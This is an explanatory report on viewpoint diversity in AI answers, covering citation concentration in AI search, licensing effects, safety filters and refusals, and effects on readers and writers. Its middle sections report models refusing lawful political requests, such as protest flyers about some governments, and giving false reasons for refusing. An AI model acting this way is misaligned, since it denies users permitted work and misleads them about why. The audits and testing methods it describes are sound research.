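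In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated the index from IPPR's figures for each tool's ten most-cited news brands. He compared the results with figures for how British people reached online news in 2017. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than search engines, news aggregators or social media had been, and more concentrated than direct visits to news sites, the most concentrated route in 2017. The BBC's 41% share of news links in AI Overviews alone contributes 1,681 to the index, and Nielsen puts the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,000. He adds that a French study with a somewhat different method produced results around that threshold.

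Nielsen warns that the two sets of data are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what people did online, while IPPR's come from queries that a model wrote. People in 2017 also chose which links to open, so those figures reflect readers' interests as well as what search engines and social media offered. The comparison makes it likely that AI tools concentrate news links more than older routes to news did, but it can't show by how much.

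#### A larger sample with real questions

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) avoids the problem of invented queries by analysing 24,069 conversations from a website where people put their own questions to two AI search models at a time and compare the answers. The 12 models, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, gave 366,087 citations between March and May 2025. Only 9% of these went to news outlets, which are the subject of the table.

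| Models | Share of news citations going to the top 20 outlets | Number of news outlets cited | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 707 | 0.83 |
| Google | 31.9% | 881 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 1,430 | 0.77 |

The Gini index measures how unequally a system divides its citations among the sites it cites. It is 0 if every site gets the same number and approaches 1 if one site gets nearly all of them. OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations, both by this index and by the share going to their top 20 outlets, and gave Reuters 22.8% of their news citations. But Perplexity's models had a higher Gini index than Google's, even though Perplexity's top 20 outlets received a smaller share of citations than Google's did.

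Rarely cited sources explain this. A system that cites the national newspaper 50 times, the broadcaster 30 times and the local paper 20 times has a Gini index of 0.20. If it also cites ten small blogs once each, the Gini index rises to 0.72, because most of the sites now have far fewer citations than the top three. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, however, falls from 3,800 to about 3,150. The system has become slightly less dependent on its main sources, yet the Gini index makes it look much narrower. A high Gini index is therefore ambiguous for minority views, since it can result from excluding small sites or from including many of them.

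#### Beyond the news

In the 2026 audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, ChatGPT had the highest Gini index, at 0.648, followed by Gemini at 0.595, Perplexity at 0.563 and Copilot at 0.492. These figures cover every kind of website, so they aren't comparable with Yang's, which cover only news outlets.

The engines cited 7,675 websites. The 25 most popular received only 23.8% of all citations, and about 59% of the sites received just one. Citations were therefore much less concentrated across questions about health, politics and the environment than in news, where IPPR and Yang found heavy dependence on one or two outlets.

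The top 25 sources were largely institutional. Government websites received 33.0% of the citations in this group, Wikipedia 15.2%, and academic publishers and research sites 14.6%. Reddit, YouTube and other social media sites received 8.8%, and few news outlets made the list. Those government sites received about 8% of all citations, however, and Wikipedia less than 4%.

### The political lean of the sources

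Yang also found that the news citations leaned left. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 26.3% from Google's. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2%, and most of the remaining citations went to outlets in the centre. Among the news citations with a quality rating, 90% to 96% went to outlets rated high-quality.

The political labels are rough because they describe an outlet's audience, not its articles. They are based on which links registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. By this measure, the *New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* are in the centre, while the Spanish newspaper *El País*, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC are on the left. Some of the apparent lean may only reflect that few Republicans share foreign news. The broad centre could also hide a lean, since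 an American conservative would be unlikely to call the *New York Times* neutral.

It is also unclear whether AI search leans further left than ordinary search. Yang cites earlier audits in which Google also favoured left-leaning sources, and a comparison across 11 countries by Jaidka and Furniturewala in which an AI search tool leaned slightly less left than Google News. Dai and colleagues found that language models leaned further left than BM25 and dense retrievers, but those methods match a query to text and may give little weight to an outlet's reputation, which Google News probably does consider. These results would be consistent if both language models and commercial search engines favour well-known outlets, many of which lean left.

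Companies may have little commercial reason to change the mix of sources. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose the better one. Users preferred longer answers, but he found that the sources' politics and quality had no significant effect on their choices. Most of the conversations weren't about politics, so people might care more about the sources when they ask about an election.

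### Does a licence make an outlet more prominent?

*The Guardian*, which has a licence with OpenAI, was ChatGPT's most-cited news source in IPPR's audit. The licence may have made it more prominent, but *The Guardian* also came first on Google's Gemini, so OpenAI's licence can't be the whole explanation. Its large, free-to-read website may also have helped. IPPR presents the effect of licensing as a possibility, and warns that smaller and local publishers could lose out if licensed outlets do appear more prominently.

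The best evidence comes from Germany. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues (2025) compared more than 24,000 answers collected over five weeks from ChatGPT's website and its API, which programmers use to send questions to a model automatically. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, *Die Welt* and *Bild* received about 13% of all references on the website but 2% through the API. *Die Welt* ranked first among sources on the website and 61st through the API, while *Bild* ranked fifth and 158th.

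The questions were the same, so the gap comes from how OpenAI sets up the two services, but this doesn't show that the licence is responsible. The website also favoured popular outlets in general. Public broadcasters, which are not part of Axel Springer, received 34.6% of its references, compared with 12.2% through the API. Their share was nearly three times as high on the website, while that of *Die Welt* and *Bild* was more than six times as high, so a general preference for popular outlets might explain only part of the difference for those two papers. The researchers found that licensed outlets were more present on the website, but they found no clear or consistent pattern in how ChatGPT used traditional journalism.

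Publishers' licensing deals may also affect which news outlets AI systems cite. In Yang's lists, *El País*, the Spanish sports newspaper *AS* and *Le Monde* were all among the 20 news outlets that OpenAI's models cited most, but none was in the top 20 for Google or Perplexity. The Reuters Institute names Prisa Media, which owns the two Spanish papers, and *Le Monde* among the large publishers with AI licences. A licence would explain why a Spanish sports newspaper ranked seventh in a sample of mixed questions. But Yang couldn't see how the systems chose their sources, and he didn't test the effect of licences.

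AI systems can cite a news site without a licence from its publisher. When Bridgman and Owen ran their tests, no Canadian news organisation had a licensing agreement comparable to the American and British ones, yet about half of the answers linked to a Canadian news site. The rates were 69% for Gemini, 66% for Claude, 45% for Grok and 29% for ChatGPT.

A licence can give an AI system material from behind a paywall, which may help explain why ChatGPT's website cites one licensed publisher much more than the API does. None of these audits shows that AI companies deliberately rank their partners higher. A stronger test would track a publisher's share of citations before and after it signs a licence, and compare it with similar publishers that don't sign.

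If licences do make publishers more prominent, they could tilt answers in opposite political directions in different countries. In Germany, OpenAI's partner owns two conservative newspapers, while in Britain one of its partners is the left-of-centre *Guardian*.

### Concentrated systems with different sources

A person who uses several AI search systems may see a much wider range of sources than any one of them provides. Miyazaki and Thompson asked five models about each of the 35 Senate races daily for the 18 days before the November 2026 election, and collected 15,750 answers. Two models asked the same question on the same day usually shared less than 10% of their sources.

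The models also cited different kinds of source. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own sites. More than half of Claude's went to news, and it almost never cited government or campaign sites. Among news outlets, GPT most often used the Associated Press, Claude used Yahoo, Gemini used PBS and Grok used the *New York Times*.

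Yang found a similar pattern in 2025. He scored how alike each pair of models was in the news outlets they cited, with 1 meaning that both divided their citations among outlets in the same proportions. Pairs from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58.

These findings are compatible with high concentration within each system. Suppose a second system also gives 50%, 30% and 20% of its links to three outlets, all different from the first system's three. Each system has a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 3,800. If both give the same number of links, their combined index is only 1,900, because each outlet's share is halved. A person who compares both systems draws on twice as many outlets, but Nielsen's figures describe the situation of someone who uses only one and so gains nothing from the other.

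The differences could divide the public. A voter who uses GPT may read what candidates promise on their own websites, while a neighbour who uses Claude reads who is ahead in the polls, and neither would know what the other's assistant left out.

### More outlets don't always mean more viewpoints

The audits by Yang and by Allaham and Diakopoulos count websites rather than arguments. For example, ten sites that rewrite a council's press release about holiday flats offer one viewpoint, while one newspaper article that quotes a tenant, an owner and a zoning reformer offers three.

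Different outlets can also publish the same text. Yahoo republishes stories from many other publishers, so Claude might cite a news agency story on Yahoo while GPT cites the same story on the agency's own site. An overlap of less than 10% would then make the models' information look more different than it is.

The answers don't follow the sources closely either. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) reports what ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok told voters about six of the 2026 races over two months. The four chatbots agreed on health care, but their answers on prices varied and Grok leaned Republican. The two projects used different questions, so they can't show how much the choice of sources affected the answers. They suggest that chatbots can use different websites and still agree on one issue while disagreeing on another.

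Some of the apparent variety in sources comes from pages that AI wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detection program on 19,154 of the cited pages and found that about 16% were probably AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because the program missed nearly a third of the articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. About 97% of the flagged pages were outside the 25 most popular websites. A long list of obscure sources can therefore include many pages written by similar models rather than by residents or campaigners.

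Asking for variety doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues told ChatGPT to use a broad mix of sources, it listed 1.9 times as many sites in the web version and 1.4 times as many through the API. The added sites included highly partisan outlets, one with reported ties to the Russian government, and some addresses that didn't exist. The researchers suspect ChatGPT may simply pick sites whose language differs from that of mainstream outlets. So asking for more sources on the rentals debate could produce an angrier argument for the cap and still leave out zoning.

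## How safety filters and refusals treat minority and critical views

A safety filter can remove a view from an answer even if the view made it through training and retrieval. A filter is unlikely to block the zoning argument, but it may block a request from a tenants' group for a leaflet defending people who occupy empty holiday flats. Few residents support the occupiers, and what they do may be illegal.

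### Four ways to withhold a view

Many companies run a classifier alongside the model. It scores the user's message or the model's draft for categories such as violence or hate, and blocks anything above a cut-off. If the tenants' request gets past the classifier, the model may still decline it because post-training taught it to refuse such requests. It may also deflect, perhaps with general remarks about housing rights and a link to the council's complaints page. Or it may answer but treat the two sides unequally, for example by giving the council's case in four confident paragraphs and the occupiers' case in half a sentence beginning "some activists claim".

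Outside testers can detect blocks and refusals much more easily than the other two. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Some blocks were error messages, such as DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk". The researchers found most refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat". Deflections have no standard wording, so they had to read answers to find them and left them out of the refusal rates. In one case, DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with text calling it an "inalienable part of China".

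Anyone can see a half-sentence hedge, but a tester needs a comparison to show that it is unfair. She also can't tell whether it comes from safety training, the sources or a sensible reading of the evidence. Asking the model doesn't help, because the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable. GPT-4.1 often gave the length of a page as its reason for refusing to reproduce it. It refused a page about the persecution of Uyghurs on those grounds, yet in the researchers' repeated tests it reproduced a longer page more than 380 times.

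### How a classifier comes to flag harmless text

Developers train a moderation classifier on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and it learns which words go with each label. Suppose 10% of the training comments are abusive, but 60% of those containing the word "lesbian" are, because the comments come from forums where people use it as an insult. The classifier then learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse, so it rates "my lesbian neighbours" as more likely to be abusive than "my neighbours". Raters who don't know a dialect may also mislabel friendly banter as harmful, and the classifier will copy their mistake.

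Researchers at Google described the problem with identity terms in 2018. Deas and colleagues cite two 2019 studies, by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, as early work on bias against African American Language in toxicity detection. Those classifiers were much simpler than current ones, but Dai and colleagues cite two 2025 audits in which commercial moderation systems were still more likely to wrongly flag text about identity groups. One of the audits, by Hartmann and colleagues, found that the systems also missed real hate speech, so making a filter stricter or more lenient would reduce one error and increase the other.

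Slurs that a group has reclaimed are especially difficult for filters, because the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting from a friend. Attitudes to such words also differ within a community, as Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) stress in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, so no single cut-off can suit everyone in it.

OpenAI offers its moderation classifier as a separate service, so Dai and colleagues could test it directly. The classifier flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia pages, 81.5% of those for violence. The flagged pages included an account of human rights violations in Turkmenistan and a biographical passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The classifier was reacting to the subject rather than to anyone's opinion. It could still flag a government's critics more often than its defenders, because critics have to describe the abuses they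 allege.

### Refusing to criticise some governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten models treat governments alike. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, and one of the ten models was Meta's. In March 2026, researchers collected 13,524 answers about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

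When the researchers asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast refused none. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% for the permissive places and 30% for the restrictive ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%, respectively. Claude wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none of the five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it claimed that it couldn't make such a flyer about "any other political leader" either.

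The Board is concerned that models may be spreading the effect of repressive laws to users in other countries. Taiwan doesn't fit that explanation well, because it has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to be careful about topics that are often hotly disputed, whatever the local law.

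By contrast, the models refused 41% of requests for an opinion for both groups of places. But the researchers demanded a yes or no, and they counted answers that set out both sides without choosing as refusals. An answer with perfect Overton pluralism could therefore count as a refusal, so this figure is poor evidence of narrowness. When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting if the place was restrictive, often because of the danger to the protester.

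The researchers asked all their questions in English from Australia and turned off the cloud providers' extra content filters. The results therefore reflect the models' own behavior, and people using a chatbot app might encounter more blocked responses.

#### Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The other five models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

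Some answers were so inaccurate that they were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

Training data may explain some of the refusals, because state media and censorship affect the Chinese text that every developer can collect. If it explained all of them, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Models refused more often when prompts were in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese models and others. The gap between Chinese models and others also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against a general difference in quality or caution as the cause. Pan and Xu think government rules are an important cause, but acknowledge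 that comparing existing models can't prove it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They changed only the place names and the word for the government between versions. The table shows how often models refused outright in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
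|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Only the place in the request changed, so it must have caused the difference. The American models also became more cautious about China, which agrees with the Oversight Board's results.

The Chinese models in the experiment also refused requests that would help people act together more often (59.7%) than requests that only expressed a view (32.6%). They refused 53.7% of organising requests even when the activity supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could bring people onto the streets. The models were less tolerant than that research would predict, since they refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked the models to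 classify such requests, three of the four correctly recognised 95.2% of them as not organising anyone, so the refusals don't come from an inability to tell the difference.

Liu and colleagues found weaker evidence that Chinese models are especially strict about politics in general. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but with only eight models, a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

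#### Differences by language and over time

The language of a request can change how a model refuses. Deflections made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, according to preliminary labels from AI reviewers. Counting only outright refusals would make these models seem more open in Chinese than they are.

A model may refuse most often in a language other than its developer's own. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested questions about political figures in different languages. Two Russian models refused very often in Russian, but Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Some of these refusals occurred only because the model didn't recognise the person. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, note that there is still little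 evidence on how political bias varies between languages.

Refusals can also change without announcement. In the second half of August 2025, the share of pages about Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused to repeat rose from 20% to 60%. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure, but each topic had only about ten pages, so the rise amounts to roughly four more refusals. They tested a similar rise for abortion more thoroughly by asking GPT-4.1 to repeat the main page on abortion 100 more times. It explicitly refused 88 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The cause is still unknown.

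### Mapping what a model will argue for

A refusal rate depends on which requests the tester chooses. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, instead tried to map the whole range of political positions that a model will argue for in essays when told to, which they call the model's Political Overton Window. Despite the name, it is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism, because each essay argues from one assigned position.

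The study used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. It asked each model to write short essays on the statements in eight extreme roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how far each essay agreed with its statement, or marked it as a refusal. The ratings place each role at a point on the two scales, and the area these points enclose is the model's window.

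The area exaggerates differences between models. On a map that runs from −10 to 10 in both directions, a model that reaches each corner covers 100% of the map, while a model that goes halfway to each corner covers only 25%, because both the width and the height are halved.

The windows of the 27 models ranged from 0.3% of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tended to grow over time, with Meta's models going from 1.7% for Llama 2 to 50.6% for Llama 4. A model's default position is distinct from the size of its window. GPT-5 mini, for example, was among the most left-wing and libertarian models when it was given no role, yet it covered 62.5% of the map. Most models failed to produce strongly authoritarian essays or essays that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

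It isn't clear whether the models refused to argue for these positions or were unable to. An older model may have a narrow window because it is bad at playing roles. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also didn't measure how good the arguments were. The zoning argument has supporters on both left and right, so it can't be placed on a map with two scales, and a model with a wide window may still be unable to make it.

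### Testing for unequal treatment with matched requests

A tester can check whether a model favours one side by writing pairs of requests that differ only in the side they take. One request might be for a leaflet for tenants picketing the town hall to demand a cap on rentals, and the other for a leaflet for owners picketing there to oppose the cap. The tester sends each request in a new conversation and asks people who don't know her theory to sort the responses into full answers, deflections and refusals.

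Suppose she sends 200 requests for each side, and the model refuses 6% of the tenants' requests and 15% of the owners'. The gap is 9 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% interval, the range of true gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data, is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and *n* is the number of requests on each side. Here it gives 9 ± 6, or about 3 to 15 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the data can't tell her whether it is minor or serious. If her 200 requests are really 20 ideas in ten wordings each, the answers aren't independent and the true interval is wider.

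Comparing the responses within each pair can make the result more precise. The model refused 12 of the tenants' requests and 30 of the owners'. If it refused both requests in 10 pairs, only the tenants' request in 2 and only the owners' in 20, the interval narrows to about 5 to 13 points. Pairs in which the model refused both requests are not evidence of unequal treatment.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which uses matched pairs of requests about international conflicts, shows that models with similar overall refusal rates can differ widely in how often they refuse only one side. GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of requests and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused 22.2%, but GPT-OSS refused only one side in 3.8% of the pairs, compared with 18.0% for Qwen.

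Swapping the sides can also make a request less believable. For example, a model may dispute the premise that a small country is threatening a large one. Poli-Bias suggests that this explains part of the unequal treatment it found, but adds that the unequal treatment still does harm, because people who ask about one version get a different analysis from people who ask about the other.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) compares how models respond to political requests and to versions of the same requests with the politics removed. If a model refuses both versions, it is probably reacting to a danger in the task, but if it refuses only the political version, the politics is more likely the reason.

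### What governments and companies ask for

China has the most explicit rules. Pan and Xu describe measures from 2023 that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia. The rules directly narrow the range of views, and they may narrow it further because companies have good reason to refuse many permitted answers when a single forbidden one could lose them their licence.

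The US executive order of July 2025 on "ideological neutrality" tells federal agencies to buy only AI models that are truth-seeking and don't favour ideological dogmas. Companies can still sell other models to the public. The order could widen the range of views in AI answers if companies stop refusing requests from conservatives that they would accept from liberals. But it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, so a company that wants government contracts might train its models to avoid arguments for such programmes. This could also affect the answers the public gets, because companies often supply the same model to the government and the public.

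OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it would give more priority to "intellectual freedom". Under its Model Spec, the public guidelines for its models' behaviour, models should take an objective point of view by default and describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources. This should bring more views into each answer, though a view that appears mainly on campaign blogs may not qualify. In October 2025 the company also published a test of political bias that counts unjustified refusals, one-sided coverage and the model stating its own political opinions as bias. Training models to avoid all of these would favour a calm survey of the main positions, which broadens individual answers but could make everyone's answer the same.

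Anthropic trains Claude to be "politically even-handed". Its November 2025 evaluation uses matched requests from opposing political sides and scores whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge counterarguments and whether the model refuses. This can detect a model that writes a good essay for one party and a poor one for the other, but not the loss of a view that belongs to neither side, because the evaluation includes no requests for such views.

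The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. Readers would then know to look elsewhere for the missing view, though the answer would still omit it.

### The case for filters

Some views are rare because most people find them abusive or because acting on them would hurt somebody. A leaflet that gives a landlord's home address and urges people to burn the house down expresses a viewpoint, but few people would call its absence a loss of diversity. The models in the Oversight Board's audit refused more than 90% of requests for material that justified or satirized violence. Some of the refused satire was probably harmless, but the refusal rate differed little between the two groups of countries.

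Filtering can also protect minority views. Dai and colleagues point out that Facebook's failure to moderate posts in Myanmar contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya, and that harassment silences marginalised people online. Careless filtering can silence them too. People have reported that platforms removed their posts about experiencing hate speech and left the hate speech up.

There is strong evidence that filters suppress viewpoints on Chinese politics and criticism of some other authoritarian governments, but little evidence that they do so in ordinary disputes in democracies. The Wikipedia audit found refusal rates of only 1.2% to 3.9%, and the pages it used don't argue for a side. If a model won't repeat a page about abortion, people on both sides lose the same information. Few audits have given current models matched requests about rents, taxes or schools, and even fewer have measured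 the brief hedges models add to their answers.

Partial answers may also be replacing refusals. GPT-5 refused less than a third as many of the Wikipedia pages as GPT-4.1, but it more often offered a "neutral" summary or a version with passages removed. Most refusal counts would record a success if a model returned the tenants' leaflet without its defence of the occupation.

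## What narrower answers do to readers, writers and later models

A narrow answer doesn't necessarily narrow its reader's views. Someone who asks a chatbot about short-term rentals may still hear the zoning argument from the local paper or a neighbour. The omission matters more if AI answers replace those sources, or if people repeat the answers in their own writing. *Narrowing the Horizon* adds a concern about agenda-setting, in which the topics people hear about most become the ones they consider important. Experiments have tested some short-term effects, but most evidence on long-term effects comes from simulations.

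### Readers of *The Washington Post*

In October and November 2024, *The Washington Post* ran an experiment on its website. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the records of 37,561 readers. When a reader first searched the site, the newspaper randomly assigned them to see either ordinary results alone or an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above those results. Both groups searched the same archive.

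The researchers used software to sort the articles into 58 topics, then counted both the articles people opened and the AI answers on their screens. They defined shared information as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group. Readers who saw AI answers consumed 69% more shared information on average, and any two of them overlapped more in what they read, although their reading was also less concentrated.

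| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who saw something on a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Effective number of topics per reader, for those with two or more articles or answers | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics for the whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Share of the group's reading on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% |

Overlap and breadth could both rise because readers with AI answers consumed more in total. Average consumption of shared topics rose from 0.68 to 1.14 articles or answers, while consumption of all other topics rose from 0.69 to 1.34. Shared topics therefore fell from about 50% of readers' consumption to about 46%. For example, suppose one reader follows only the election and another follows only housing. If AI answers lead both to read about the election, housing and one further topic each, they overlap more and each reads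 more widely.

The size of the effect depends on counting an AI answer as equal to an article. Counted this way, answers made up 42% of what the AI group consumed, but they contained only about 6% of the words. When Lee and colleagues gave each answer half the weight, shared consumption still rose, but by about half as much. When they counted only opened articles, the proportion of readers reached by shared topics fell slightly, to 35.1%, and individual reading was no longer significantly less concentrated. Almost all the extra shared consumption therefore consists of short summaries. Many people probably read them, since time on search pages rose by 58%.

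The experiment measured topics rather than viewpoints, so an answer about rentals that leaves out zoning could count towards the same topics as one that includes it. The researchers warn that summaries may favour particular accounts or obscure disagreement.

All the articles also came from one newspaper, whose editors had already decided which stories and arguments to publish. On the open web, AI search systems choose between publishers and often rely heavily on a few news outlets, so people could read about more topics from fewer sources. An experiment within a single archive can't detect that. It also can't show how AI answers affect people who stop visiting news sites, because all its participants were already searching a news site.

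### Writing with an AI assistant

AI may influence people more directly when it helps them write. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

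People whose writing assistant praised social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good. An assistant that criticised social media had an equally strong effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Even when the assistant contradicted their own opinion, only 30% of participants noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

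In the same year, Padmakumar and He found that different people's argumentative essays became more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the base version of GPT-3. This agrees with the later evidence that post-training reduces variety, though both models are now long out of date.

A larger follow-up to the opinion experiment appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants' attitudes ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. This held even for people who accepted none of its suggestions.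 Scientific American reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

New information can't fully explain the shift. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than a plain list of the same arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ideas it offered, which may explain the difference. For example, a resident who would have thought of the zoning rules might instead spend her time deciding whether she agrees with a suggested sentence about rents, and never get to zoning even if she rejects the sentence.

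People also adjust simpler judgements to match an AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs about a third of the time.

The researchers in the writing experiments made the assistants strongly one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant that gives both main positions would probably influence people less, although it could still distract them from a third position. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

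#### Writers from different cultures

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested a writing assistant that had not been told to take a side. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The model often suggested pizza, sushi and Christmas, but it offered Indian suggestions when the writer had already mentioned something Indian.

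Suggested text made up 53% of the Indian participants' essays and 42% of the Americans'. Both groups finished faster with suggestions, but the Indians had to accept more of them for a similar gain in speed, and they edited suggestions in more of their essays. The suggestions made essays from the same country more alike and moved the Indians' style towards the Americans'. Some Indians described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might.

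This study is closer to everyday use than the persuasion experiments. But its sample was small, and the essays could be as short as 50 words. Favourite foods also aren't a contested topic, so the results are better evidence of lost cultural detail than of lost viewpoints.

### From laboratory results to a forecast about society

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) draw on many such findings in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* to argue that human expression and thought may gradually become more uniform as billions of people use similar models. Their article covers language, perspectives and reasoning, and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* labels it as opinion.

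The evidence is strongest for effects on writing. After a model polishes a text, the writer's politics, personality and age are harder to infer from it. In creative tasks, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas and described them in more detail, but different people's ideas were more similar.

Other evidence in the article concerns only the models. In one study, researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values 1,000 times and found much less variation in its answers than in people's. Users may therefore encounter a narrower range of answers, but the study doesn't show whether this changes them. The article's 2025 preprint also cites signs that writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. This evidence comes from outside the laboratory, but it doesn't establish that views have also become less varied, since people can let a model tidy their sentences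 without changing their minds.

The forecast goes further than any of these findings. It assumes that small, immediate effects build up over years and that people don't adapt. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet followed users long enough to find out. Some people do adapt. Mor Naaman, who worked on both opinion experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

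### How AI text returns to later models

Narrowing could also build up through the web. People publish model-written text, and crawlers collect it. Developers then train new models on it, or search systems retrieve it for current ones, and those models' answers end up on the web too. If each round repeats common views more reliably than rare ones, the rare ones disappear first.

Retrieval can complete this loop much faster than training, because an answer that someone posts today can become a source as soon as a search engine indexes it. This probably happens already, since Allaham and Diakopoulos found AI-written pages among the sources that AI search engines cited. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates models retrieving their own earlier answers, points out that human writers can feed the loop too. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write her own article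 about the ones it lists. An AI-text detector wouldn't flag the article, although its content came from a model.

#### How a rare view disappears by chance

Suppose 100 web pages discuss rentals and only one makes the zoning argument. A very simple model makes 100 copies, each of a page drawn at random from all 100. These copies become the material for the next round.

Each draw misses the zoning page with probability 0.99, so the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a view on five pages the chance is 0.6%, and for a view on 55 pages it is practically zero. The procedure treats every page equally, so zoning keeps a 1% share on average and will sometimes gain a page or two. But once a round leaves no copy of the zoning page, later rounds can't bring it back. Over ten rounds, the chance that the zoning argument disappears exceeds 80%.

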